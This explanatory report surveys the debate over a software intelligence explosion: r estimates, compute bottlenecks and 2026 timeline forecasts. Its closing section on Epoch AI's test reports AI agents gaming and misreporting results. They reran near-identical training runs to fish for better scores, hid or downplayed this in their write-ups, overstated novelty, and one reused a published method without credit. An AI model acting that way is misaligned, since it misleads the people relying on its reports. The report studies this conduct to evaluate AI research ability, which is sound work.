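If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as A rises. If it is smaller, growth slows down. The threshold is λ = β, or r = 1, where software keeps doubling at a steady pace. Since β = λ/r, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by

2^(λ(1 − 1/r))

With λ = 0.6 and r = 1.3, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by about 1.10, so the next doubling takes 9% less time. An endless series of these doublings would take about 11 times as long as the first one. With r = 0.7, each doubling cuts the growth rate by about 16%, so the next takes 20% longer. The table assumes the first doubling takes one month.

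| Gain in A | r = 1.3 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32× (5 doublings) | 4.2 months | 5 months | 7.4 months |
| 1,000× (10 doublings) | 6.7 months | 10 months | 25 months |
| 1,000,000× (20 doublings) | 9.3 months | 20 months | Nearly 15 years |
| Infinite | 11 months | Never | Never |

The three cases look similar at first, so it would be hard to tell from the first few doublings whether an explosion had begun, especially with noisy measurements. Even with r = 0.7, software improves about 110-fold in the first year before progress becomes slow.

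Eth and Davidson's own figure for r = 0.7 is about 30-fold in a bit under a year, because they ignore the penalty for working in parallel and so in effect use λ = 1. A lower λ makes additional researchers less useful, but for the same r, the difficulty of finding new ideas also rises more slowly. Both the explosion and the slowdown are therefore more gradual.

These gains are also smaller than they look. In Forethought's later paper on the speed and size of the explosion, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate that doubling training efficiency equals about two doublings of A, because the developer gets smarter AI as well as AI that needs less compute. By that estimate, a 1,000× gain in A corresponds to only about a 32× gain in training efficiency, or 1.4 years of ordinary progress at the illustrative rate of 12.3× a year.

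### Why the explosion has to stop

The infinite value the model reaches after 11 months is physically impossible, because a fixed set of chips performs a limited number of operations a second and an expert's work must take some minimum number of operations, however good the algorithm. Davidson and Houlden point out that no software could make a basic calculator perform like a top expert. Close to the limit, more research brings almost no improvement, so r must fall towards zero. Growth slows once r drops below 1, which could happen long before software reaches the limit.

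Training time is another obstacle. In the example with r = 1.3, the 21st doubling would take four and a half days, far less than the months a large training run now takes. Eth and Davidson reply that a developer can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A 30× gain could make the next run a third as long and still leave a 10× gain for improving the model. Developers could also improve the tools around a model, or its post-training, without repeating the pretraining.

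Davidson and Houlden added this trade-off to their simulations by using up one extra doubling of software each time the pace of progress doubled. Their main probabilities changed by no more than two percentage points. That result depends on training runs continuing to shrink without hitting a new obstacle. Nobody has tested whether they can do so at anything like this speed.

### How researchers estimate r

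Researchers can estimate r before full automation. When software and research effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. Eth and Davidson collected estimates of r for several fields, most of them made by Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under constraints) | 1.1 |
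| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | 4 |

The estimate for image recognition has the best data, but even its 90% range runs from 0.8 to 2.4. The figure for algorithms in general is much rougher. It comes from dividing a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees, and Eth and Davidson advise treating it especially cautiously.

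Research effort is hard to measure. *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that counts of papers in one field miss ideas borrowed from other fields, and that companies also use academic work. It concludes that the existing estimates fall on both sides of 1 and that experiments would be the best way to narrow their range.

The rate of software progress, the other half of the ratio, is no better known for language models. If research effort doubles every year, software progress of 3× a year, or 1.6 doublings, would give an r of about 1.6. But the widest published interval, 1.5× to 64× a year, would allow any r from 0.6 to 6.

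Eth and Davidson settle on a range of about 1 to 4 under present conditions and 0.5 to 2 with fixed chips. Davidson and Houlden start from the estimate for image recognition and adjust it step by step.

| Adjustment | r after the adjustment |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Post-training improves too | 4 |
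| The number of chips for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger clusters to find new methods for | 1.7 |
| Easier improvements run out before full automation | 1.2 |

The outcome depends on the doubling from 1.4 to 2.8, which is based on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Without it, every later figure halves and the final one is 0.6, so the loop would fade. Davidson and Houlden give a separate range of 1 to 2 for efficiency alone, but that range leaves out the reductions for fixed hardware.

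The reduction from 3 to 1.7 may be too small for language models. Davidson and Houlden based it on two estimates of progress in image recognition, where the measured doubling time rises from 9 to 16 months when the target ability stays fixed. In language models, Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the historical gain to changes that became more valuable as compute grew. Researchers working on fixed chips could not rely on that growth.

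To allow for errors in all these steps, Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for the starting value of r, which implies about a 60% chance that r starts above 1. They chose the width of the range by judgement, so the probability also depends on their judgement.

### Three years of progress in one

Davidson and Houlden also estimate an about 60% chance that the loop will fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and an about 20% chance that it will fit more than ten years into the same period. The first ChatGPT came three years after GPT-2, and o3 came about three years after that. A jump of the same size would start from AI that already matched human researchers.

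The forecast begins with a one-off speed-up. Davidson and Houlden suppose that the developer replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. With a parallel exponent of 0.6 and half the weight on thinking rather than experiments, the 30 copies multiply the pace of progress by 30^0.3, or 2.8. The higher speed multiplies it by a further 30^0.5, or 5.5, a larger factor because one fast researcher does not have to coordinate with itself. The combined speed-up is 15×. A survey of five AI researchers implied between 10× and 28×, depending on how the interviewer asked the question.

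Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8×, within a range of 2× to 32×, because weaker AI would already have found some of the easy improvements. Half of ordinary progress comes from added compute, which fixed hardware rules out. Software must therefore improve six times as fast as usual to deliver three years of ordinary progress in one year, and 20 times as fast to deliver ten years of progress in that time.

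A calculation can separate the effect of this initial speed-up from that of the feedback loop. The simulations draw the speed-up from a range of 2× to 32×, with equal ratios equally likely, so the chance that it exceeds 6× is log(32/6)/log(32/2), or 60%. The last column of the table shows the probabilities if progress stayed at its initial pace until it reached the limits of software.

| Progress | Time taken | Forecast | Constant pace |
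|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| 10 years | 1 year | 18% | 10% |
| 3 years | 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years | 4 months | 12% | 0% |

The feedback loop adds nothing to the headline probability of 60%, because simulations in which progress accelerates roughly cancel out those in which it fades. The forecast of three years of progress in one year therefore depends mostly on the initial speed-up, and arguing only that r is slightly below 1 does not refute it. The loop becomes important for more extreme outcomes, such as ten years of progress in four months.

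In the median case, the loop barely accelerates. Because the chips for experiments don't multiply along with the AI researchers, Davidson and Houlden use an exponent of 0.3 in place of λ. With r = 1.2, each doubling then raises the pace by only 3.5%. This calculation assumes that extra thinking can partly make up for scarce experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got conflicting results on this assumption from two versions of their model.

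### How far away the limits are

The forecast also depends on how much software can improve before it reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first fully automated AI researcher takes 10^28 FLOP, compared with about 10^24 for a human lifetime of learning. Matching human efficiency would then be a 10,000-fold gain, and they allow for a limit anywhere from 100-fold to a millionfold.

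They think AI could learn far more efficiently than the brain, and they estimate the possible gain by multiplying guesses for each way of improving on it. People spend only a small part of their lives studying material relevant to their jobs, so concentrating on relevant material might give a factor of 3 to 10. Better teaching material might give 3 to 300, and freedom from the brain's physical constraints 3 to 100. The largest factor, 10 to 100,000, comes from giving a brain-sized network much more to learn from, because by the Chinchilla rule the brain has far too many connections for the amount it experiences.

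That last factor is doubtful because the rule comes from transformers. If Gwern is right that brains generalise well because of their extra connections, then the connections Davidson and Houlden count as waste help make the brain efficient.

Their guesses multiply to between 10^4 and 10^14, but they cut the upper figure to 10^10 in case they had counted some gains twice. Adding the gap between AI and the brain puts the limits 6 to 16 powers of ten away, which is 6 to 16 years of progress at 10× a year. The largest gain in training efficiency they found for any system was about 100-fold, for GPT-2 over three years, so almost all of this range is beyond what researchers have achieved.

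The limits affect the result well before software reaches them. Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls in a straight line from its starting value to zero at the limits. If r starts at 1.2 and the limits are 11 powers of ten away, r drops to 1 after a sixth of that distance, and acceleration ends after a gain of about 70×. If r instead stayed high until software was close to its limits, the explosion would go much further. They admit that the straight line could be badly wrong in either direction.

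In 40% of the simulations, the limits are less than ten years of progress away, so ten years of progress can't happen in one year, whatever the value of r. Thirty years of progress in one year would require a gain of 10^30, or a new kind of AI that doesn't follow current scaling trends.

### Research taste instead of efficiency trends

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a faster explosion, from full automation of coding to superintelligence within a year. The model behind the scenario used values of r between 1.56 and 2.77, and each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last. If the first doubling took a month, infinitely many doublings would take just over three months. The forecasters inferred r from a guess about how long human researchers would need to get from an AI that excels at coding to one that excels at research.

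The forecasters later replaced this method with the *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025), which focuses on research taste, the skill of choosing promising experiments and learning from the results. An AI with better taste makes more progress from the same number of experiments, which matters most when chips are scarce. Improvements in taste alone accelerate the loop if they come fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

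The forecasters estimate this from three quantities: how much more value the best human researchers get from an experiment than typical researchers do, how fast AI's research taste improves with effective compute, and how fast ideas become harder to find. The evidence for the second is the weakest, because nobody has a long record of AI research taste. They infer it from how quickly AI has moved through the range of human ability on other tasks, though taste may be harder to learn than skills that are easy to score.

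In their median case, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last, so better taste alone does not cause an explosion. Doublings become shorter in 38% of simulations, and 17% are at least as explosive as the *AI 2027* model. Davidson and Houlden put the chance of initial acceleration at about 60%. The gap between 38% and 60% is modest given how different the methods are, but both estimates depend on forecasters' guesses.

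The AI Futures Project's model, unlike Davidson and Houlden's, lets the supply of chips grow, so a takeoff can be fast even when the software loop fades. With Eli Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow within a year of full coding automation. Lifland raised this to 30% after considering what the model leaves out. These estimates are not directly comparable with Forethought's 60%, since superintelligence may require much more than three years of progress.

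METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) cuts the 33 parameters of the AI Futures model to eight. The simpler model's median date for almost complete automation of AI R&D is late 2032, if compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates. In most simulations, AI efficiency rises between 1,000-fold and ten-million-fold by 2035. That is roughly 2× to 6× a year over the nine years from early 2026, so very powerful AI could arrive without a sudden software explosion.

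### Earlier dates in 2026

The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier during 2026. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added estimates based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue, which moved the dates only slightly earlier.

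In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of the project's forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. Such an AI would be good enough that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give it up. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters revised their dates in response to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI.

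On other measures, progress has still lagged behind the original scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the scenario's numerical predictions was about 65% as fast as predicted. They later raised this estimate to about 75%.

The November revision is mainly about when the loop will start. A doubled pace at one company is evidence that AI can speed up research, but a one-off speed-up would double the pace whether r was 1.3 or 0.7. To estimate r, researchers would need to see whether successive doublings took less and less time once AI supplied most of the effort.

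An earlier start could still make the explosion more likely. Davidson and Houlden expect r to fall as people use up the easier improvements, so it would be higher in 2027 than in later years. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 simulations, 35% of the runs that reached a superhuman coder in 2027 were more explosive than the *AI 2027* model, about twice the share among all runs. Kokotajlo is unsure whether this pattern is right. A later start would give the first automated researchers far more chips and could make the takeoff extremely fast.

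### When the loop includes the rest of the economy

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the growth equation to several sectors whose discoveries help one another. For example, better software can make chip research more productive, and better chips then help software research. The model also includes a financial loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth accelerates if the technological and financial loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. Software research could therefore fall short of r = 1 by itself and still contribute to an explosion.

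In a simulation based on recent AI trends, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of research in other sectors led to theoretically infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks did not prevent this as long as automation of the remaining tasks advanced quickly enough. An eventual explosion looks easier to reach here than in the software model, but the result is much weaker support for a sudden takeoff on fixed chips, because it relies on progress outside software and six years would leave time to build new chip factories.

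## Whether faster research would need more chips

Even a very large number of AI researchers may not speed up research much without more chips, because they can rarely tell whether a new training method works without training models with it. If a company gained a million AI researchers but no more chips, most of them would soon be waiting to run experiments. Planning experiments better would help for a while, but progress would slow once the planning couldn't get any better, because each further improvement in algorithms takes more experiments than the last. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calls this compute bottleneck one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion, then argues against it.

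The extreme version leaves out researchers. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses the growth equation from the previous section but replaces research effort with compute for experiments, partly to keep the model simple. With fixed chips, software then grows at the rate c × A^(−β), which falls as A rises, no matter how many AI researchers there are. If β is 0.5 and software starts out improving 3× a year, it improves about 42× in ten years, compared with 59,000× if the starting pace had continued.

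### A ceiling on the speed of research

Economists have a milder version, in which labour and compute can partly replace each other:

Y = [αC^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the speed of software progress, C is research compute and L is research labour, all set to 1 at today's levels. The weight α measures the importance of compute, and ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1 the inputs are interchangeable. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes C^α × L^(1−α), so extra labour always helps, though less and less. If ρ is negative, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of one limits how much the other can contribute.

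To find that limit, hold C at 1 and let L grow without end. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and the labour term disappears. What remains is

Y = α^(1/ρ)

No amount of labour can push research past this speed. The table shows the results for α = 0.5.

| ρ | 1,000 times the labour | 100,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2× |
| −0.4 | 4.9× | 5.5× | 5.7× |
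| −0.2 | 10× | 20× | 32× |
| −0.1 | 18× | 66× | 1,024× |
| 0 | 32× | 316× | No limit |

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett used this formula in a newsletter for Epoch AI. They acknowledged that nobody had a good estimate of ρ for AI research, but noted that labour and capital are complements in much of the economy. One study of American manufacturing implies a ρ of about −0.4. Erdil and Barnett concluded that with a value like this, the feedback loop would fade before software became ten times more efficient. Davidson could not tell how they got the tenfold figure, but his reconstruction put the ceiling on speed at about 6×.

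Fitting three years of ordinary progress into one year on fixed chips would take software progress at about six times its usual pace. That is just above that ceiling, so ρ = −0.4 would narrowly rule it out. It would also shrink the one-off speed-up in Davidson and Houlden's forecast. Their example of 30 times as many researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast, gave a 15× speed-up because the forecast in effect set ρ to 0. The same labour gives about 7.5× at ρ = −0.2 and 4.3× at ρ = −0.4.

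### Davidson's replies

Davidson doubts that figures from factories apply to AI research. Economists' estimates of ρ run from about −1.2 to −0.15, and they typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two. An intelligence explosion would change that ratio by factors of thousands. The estimates also cover only the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers would become smarter and faster too. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. If that guess is right, better researchers would reach the ceiling for ρ = −0.4 without any increase in their number.

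Estimates over longer periods tend to give values of ρ closer to zero. The economist Chad Jones has suggested that this is because a factory can't do much with a sudden influx of workers, but given time, people invent production methods that suit the new mix of workers and equipment. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise their work within days or weeks. That is speculative, since they would also need experiments to test a new way of doing research.

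His more important reply is that software progress reduces the compute each experiment needs. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs to the formula then grow with A, the level of software. Doubling both inputs doubles the output, whatever the value of ρ, so research effort is proportional to A. The condition for an explosion is again r > 1, as it would be without a bottleneck.

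A sceptic can answer that small experiments on weak models teach researchers little, and that progress depends on the number of experiments near the size of the largest training runs. Efficiency gains don't raise that number, because the largest runs use the better algorithms too. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments. He also notes that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. If these experiments were the bottleneck, progress should have slowed. This is weaker evidence about any single company, which may have kept running about as many near-frontier experiments as before by spending more on chips.

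History since 2012 offers another test of the formula. A reader of Davidson's note estimated that the compute available for AI experiments had grown about 100-million-fold in 13 years, while research labour had grown perhaps a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold. The formula also limits the gains from extra chips. At ρ = −0.4, a company with a fixed staff could never get more than a 6× speed-up from them, so labour should have become a severe bottleneck and companies should have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on compute. Instead, they spent a growing share. Davidson found this persuasive evidence against the simple formula, but much less so if C stands for near-frontier experiments, because their number has not grown as sharply.

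The same reader imagined a company with the same chips as OpenAI, but whose staff think ten times more slowly and are no better than OpenAI's average researcher. That company would surely make much slower progress. If so, it would be a strange coincidence if faster and better thinking stopped helping at exactly the level of OpenAI's present staff.

Some ways of improving AI, such as building better tools around an existing model, also need few large experiments. Davidson argues that only one such method has to keep working, because researchers will switch to whichever is least limited by compute. That method would also have to improve AI enough to cause a sudden takeoff.

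Davidson finds a ceiling below 10× implausible and one below 30× somewhat implausible, and thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. He argues that the exact value within this range matters little until labour has grown about 100,000-fold, but with a thousand times the labour, research already runs 32 times as fast at ρ = 0 and only 10 times as fast at ρ = −0.2. Making ten years of progress in one year requires about 20 times the usual pace, which takes 400 times today's labour at ρ = 0 and roughly 100,000 times at ρ = −0.2.

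Forethought's note gives a tentative 10–40% chance that effective training compute will grow at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware. That would be five years of ordinary progress at Forethought's rounded rate of 10× a year. The estimate already accounts for compute bottlenecks, which Davidson concludes probably won't stop an explosion early on but could well do so after a few tenfold gains.

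### What the companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu tried to replace the factory figures with 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The data cover staff numbers, wages, the rental price of chips and the compute used for research. When the price of compute falls relative to wages, a company that can easily replace people with chips will shift strongly towards chips. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures the size of this shift and equals 1/(1 − ρ). Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

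In their first version, the inputs are labour and raw compute. The estimate of σ is 2.58, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.6 and no ceiling. The second version replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, and the estimate falls to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing unless the company could also run more near-frontier experiments.

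The two versions lead to opposite conclusions from the fact that companies have been spending a growing share of their research money on compute. The first version uses the price of a single operation, which has fallen steeply relative to wages. Spending a larger share on compute as it gets cheaper suggests that chips can replace people. The second version uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which has risen faster than wages because training runs have grown so much. Spending a larger share on compute as it gets more expensive suggests that companies can't do without it.

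If labour and compute are substitutes, an explosion needs only r > 1. If they are complements, it happens only if discoveries get easier as software improves, in which case even a team of people that never grew would eventually set one off. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence. The research compute figures are each company's training compute multiplied by one third, a ratio The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024. Using that ratio for every company and year assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments stays constant, which is a serious problem for the version that depends on that number. The staff figures also include people who do no research.

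Neither version originally allowed for better algorithms reducing the compute that experiments need. After Davidson raised this, the pair redid the first estimate, assuming that algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months. The estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. That implies a ρ of about −0.12 and, if α is 0.5, a ceiling of roughly 270×. The new estimate implies that labour and compute are weak complements, but it is within Davidson's preferred range.

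Whitfill later took a different approach with Anson Ho of Epoch AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. From 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7× a year and its staff about 2.3×, and they assume that software improved 3× a year. If companies divide their money efficiently, each input's share of research spending shows how much it contributes. Compute's share is about two thirds, so research effort grew about 3.2× a year. This gives an r of roughly 0.95, slightly below the threshold even without holding the number of chips fixed.

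If the number of chips is fixed and ρ = 0, multiplying AI researchers increases only the third of research effort that comes from labour, so r falls by a factor of three, to about 0.3. Ho and Whitfill's other estimates, which use counts of published papers and were mostly above 1, also fall below 1. For the loop to accelerate, r would have to be above 3 before this reduction.

The factor of three is based on what companies spend, which may be a poor guide to what speeds up research. Companies might buy chips partly to prepare for future demand, or find it hard to absorb new staff quickly at any salary. Forethought gives labour a weight of one half, which would divide r by two instead of three. Davidson's argument about small experiments matters more than the precise weights, because if better algorithms let researchers run proportionally more useful experiments, most of the reduction in r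 disappears.

Other things besides chips could also hold back a million AI researchers. In a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, Phil Trammell argues that progress may be limited by how well anyone can divide research into tasks, coordinate them and combine the results. Buying more chips would not remove that limit.

### How far apart the two sides are

Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, debated Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project in November 2026. In the transcript, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives a 10–20% chance of a software-only explosion within three years. He means a loop that runs for many tenfold gains before it fizzles out and delivers something like ten years of progress in six months. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil argues that the evidence is too thin for high confidence, but he doesn't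 claim to have shown that such a loop is impossible.

His forecast for full automation has moved earlier, to a median of 2040. In a previous interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he guessed around 2045 for AI that could do everything a remote worker does. The two questions differ slightly, so the change may be larger or smaller than five years.

Erdil's range overlaps with Davidson's 10–40%, even though Erdil's is for a larger jump that must happen within three years. The scepticism is therefore compatible with a substantial risk. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that their probabilities are not hugely different and that society needs a plan either way.

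### If the best methods pay off only at large scale

Even if AI researchers can run enough experiments, their discoveries may help less on fixed hardware. The transformer's advantage grew as developers added compute, and it would stop growing if they could not add more. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) argues that this makes a software intelligence explosion harder to achieve.

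Josephson's team at the University of Chicago reviewed improvements to language models since 2017 and sorted them into those that help at every scale and those that help only with a lot of compute. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a transformer needs while it processes text, is an example of the second kind. It looked unimportant when researchers introduced it in 2019, because they tested it mainly on models too small for memory to be a problem, but it became crucial as models grew.

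The team then tested several improvements on a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. Three improvements that help at every scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5×. Published estimates of the gains from methods whose benefit depends on scale are 10–50× or more, and Josephson estimates that these methods account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain. That figure is rough, because the team did not measure the scale-dependent methods at large scale and left out data and post-training.

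Josephson responds to Davidson's point about extrapolating from small experiments by arguing that "small" experiments are now much larger. An experiment on hundreds of H100s is small for a leading company but would have been enormous a few years ago. Such mid-sized experiments are probably large enough to reveal a method whose benefits depend on scale. This helps explain why progress continued while near-frontier experiments became rarer, but it also weakens the case for a bottleneck at the companies where a takeoff would begin. Their stock of chips would be fixed, but large enough to run many mid-sized experiments.

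Forethought's notes on scale-dependent algorithms estimate how much smaller efficiency gains would have been without growing compute. In the first version of the MIT reconstruction, which the notes use, efficiency rose 21,400× between 2017 and 2025 with growing compute, but only 155× with compute held at 10^18 FLOP. At fixed compute, efficiency would have doubled every 13 months instead of every seven. Nearly all of the 155× came from the switch to the transformer, so the pace would have been far slower without another discovery of that size.

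The true dependence on scale may be stronger. The MIT team counted mixture-of-experts designs as a constant 2× gain, but one study found a 7× gain at 10^22 FLOP and another found 20× at 10^20 FLOP, and in both studies the gain grew with compute. Reinforcement learning probably depends on scale too, because it needs a capable base model, though nobody has measured this cleanly. Some improvements shrink with scale. One study found that filtering training data helps small runs but hurts sufficiently large ones.

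All this could raise the estimate of progress on fixed chips as well as lower it. If each level of compute makes a new set of methods worthwhile, the number of good methods at 10^18 FLOP is weak evidence of how many there are at 10^27 or 10^32. Researchers who gained access to much larger clusters might find a great many that nobody had been able to test. A burst of software progress would then follow the hardware build-up, using the chips already built.

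Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also leaves the net effect open. It describes the argument for a bottleneck as suggestive but the evidence as shaky. It adds that some earlier analyses erred in the opposite direction by underestimating software progress.

### Davidson's answer of November 2026

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts that scale dependence counts against an explosion, because it inflates the measured rate of software progress and therefore r. He argues that the size of the error depends on how often a company measures progress. A method worth 1.1× when researchers discover it might be worth 4× once the company uses 1,000 times as much compute, and a company that measures only then will record a 4× gain.

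A company that compares each year's algorithms with the previous year's makes a much smaller error. In Davidson's invented example, it trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the company records a gain of about 3×. To remove the effect of added compute, it should train a model with the 2026 algorithms and 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5×.

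The difference matters because r depends on the logarithm of the gain. With the unrounded figure of 3.3×, the correction lowers r by 24%, enough to turn an r of 1.2 into 0.9. However, Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2 already includes a larger correction for the same problem, because they cut r from 3 to 1.7 to allow for clusters that stop growing. If real companies resembled the invented example, that cut would have been more than enough.

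Davidson's defence relies on a guess about how companies measure progress. It also doesn't apply to studies that compare algorithms across many years of growing compute, which the public estimates of r largely rely on. The corrected calculation holds compute fixed for testing the 2026 algorithms, but not for the research that found them. If researchers found some of the new methods only because they could run larger experiments that year, progress on fixed chips would be less than 2.5×.

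### The data that would settle it

Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) points out that AI companies already have much of the necessary data. The most useful figure, which Davidson's example lacks, would be how well each new generation of algorithms performs with the previous generation's compute. Measuring this would take an extra training run, which in the example would cost a third as much as the 2026 model. If companies published the gain at constant compute for several years, along with the growth in their research staff and experiment compute, researchers could estimate r much more accurately.

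Companies could also publish how they split their compute between experiments and final training runs each year, which would replace the fixed one-third ratio in Whitfill and Wu's data. Records of past experiments would show how often a method that did better in a small test also did better in a large run, and how small a test could be and still be informative. If tests using a thousandth of the frontier's compute predict the large runs well, near-frontier experiments matter much less than the sceptics think.

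*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes measuring the bottleneck directly by randomly assigning research teams different compute budgets and comparing their progress. The budgets would have to differ greatly. With α = 0.5, the production function predicts that a team with a tenth of the usual compute would work at 32% of the normal pace if ρ is 0, 28% if it is −0.2 and 24% if it is −0.4. Luck in research would hide the small differences between these predictions. With a hundredth of the compute, the predictions are 10%, 6% and 4%, which would be easier to tell apart if enough teams took part.

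## AI systems set to invent training methods in 2026

Both sides of the dispute over chips assume that AI systems can do researchers' work. In 2026, several groups tested this by giving AI agents a research problem and comparing the results with people's work. Others measured how much AI had sped up research at AI companies. The agents did badly at inventing methods, yet Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

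### Epoch AI's test

Epoch AI built InnovationEval to test whether an AI agent can discover a training method as good as a recently published human method that the model has never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a form of reinforcement learning.

In the usual kind of reinforcement learning, a model writes a whole answer and is then trained on a single score for it. DeepSeek's recipe for R1, for example, gives every token of a failed program the same negative advantage, even if the only mistake was near the end. But a failed program often produces an error message that shows what went wrong. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced SDPO, which uses that message in training. The model is given its attempt again along with the error message, and recalculates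 the probability of each token. Training then moves its original probabilities towards the recalculated ones. The model serves as its own teacher, so unlike ordinary distillation, SDPO does not need a stronger model.

Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours, worth about $6,000 at $2 an hour, and no internet access. Each agent had to invent a post-training method that beat a strong existing one, write the code, run the experiments and decide when to stop. The score was the new method's improvement over the existing one as a percentage of SDPO's improvement, so matching SDPO would have scored 100%.

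On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also slowed training a lot. When Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar amounts of training time and removed gains the agent had obtained improperly, the figure fell to 15%. Even that 15% seemed to come from copying methods Sol already knew. Fable 5 reached 2%, which Owen and Bye count as no improvement.

Both agents also overstated their results. When they got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the better scores. If scores from identical runs vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will beat the average by about 1.5 points, even if the method is useless. The agents' transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing,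 and Sol's did not mention them. Both write-ups also overstated how new the methods were. A company using such agents would need people to check every result, which would offset some of the time saved.

Newer models released before Epoch AI finished its analysis had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so the test no longer measured whether they could invent the method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO without crediting it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 fell short of the published result even when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. Part of the agents' difficulty was therefore in implementation, and would have remained even if they had thought of the right idea.

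Epoch AI compared the agents' results with a method that had worked well enough to publish. Most people given $6,000 of chip time would probably not find anything as good, so the test doesn't show that the agents were worse than a typical researcher. It also covers only one method, and Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have. The test is still good evidence that in mid-2026 a developer could not get a steady supply of methods like SDPO just by asking an agent for them.

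### Research graded by the people who had done it

Kirgis and colleagues got a similar result in July 2026 with what they call shadow evaluations. They gave agents two research questions that people had already worked on but not yet published, so the answers could not be in the models' training data. The researchers who had done the original work then graded the agents' papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both papers. The same problems appeared when the team repeated the test with a second model and different software around it.

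MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) notes that the study's coauthors wrote down their predictions before the runs, so they could not later change those predictions to fit the outcome. Still, two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and researchers may judge an attempt at their own question harshly.

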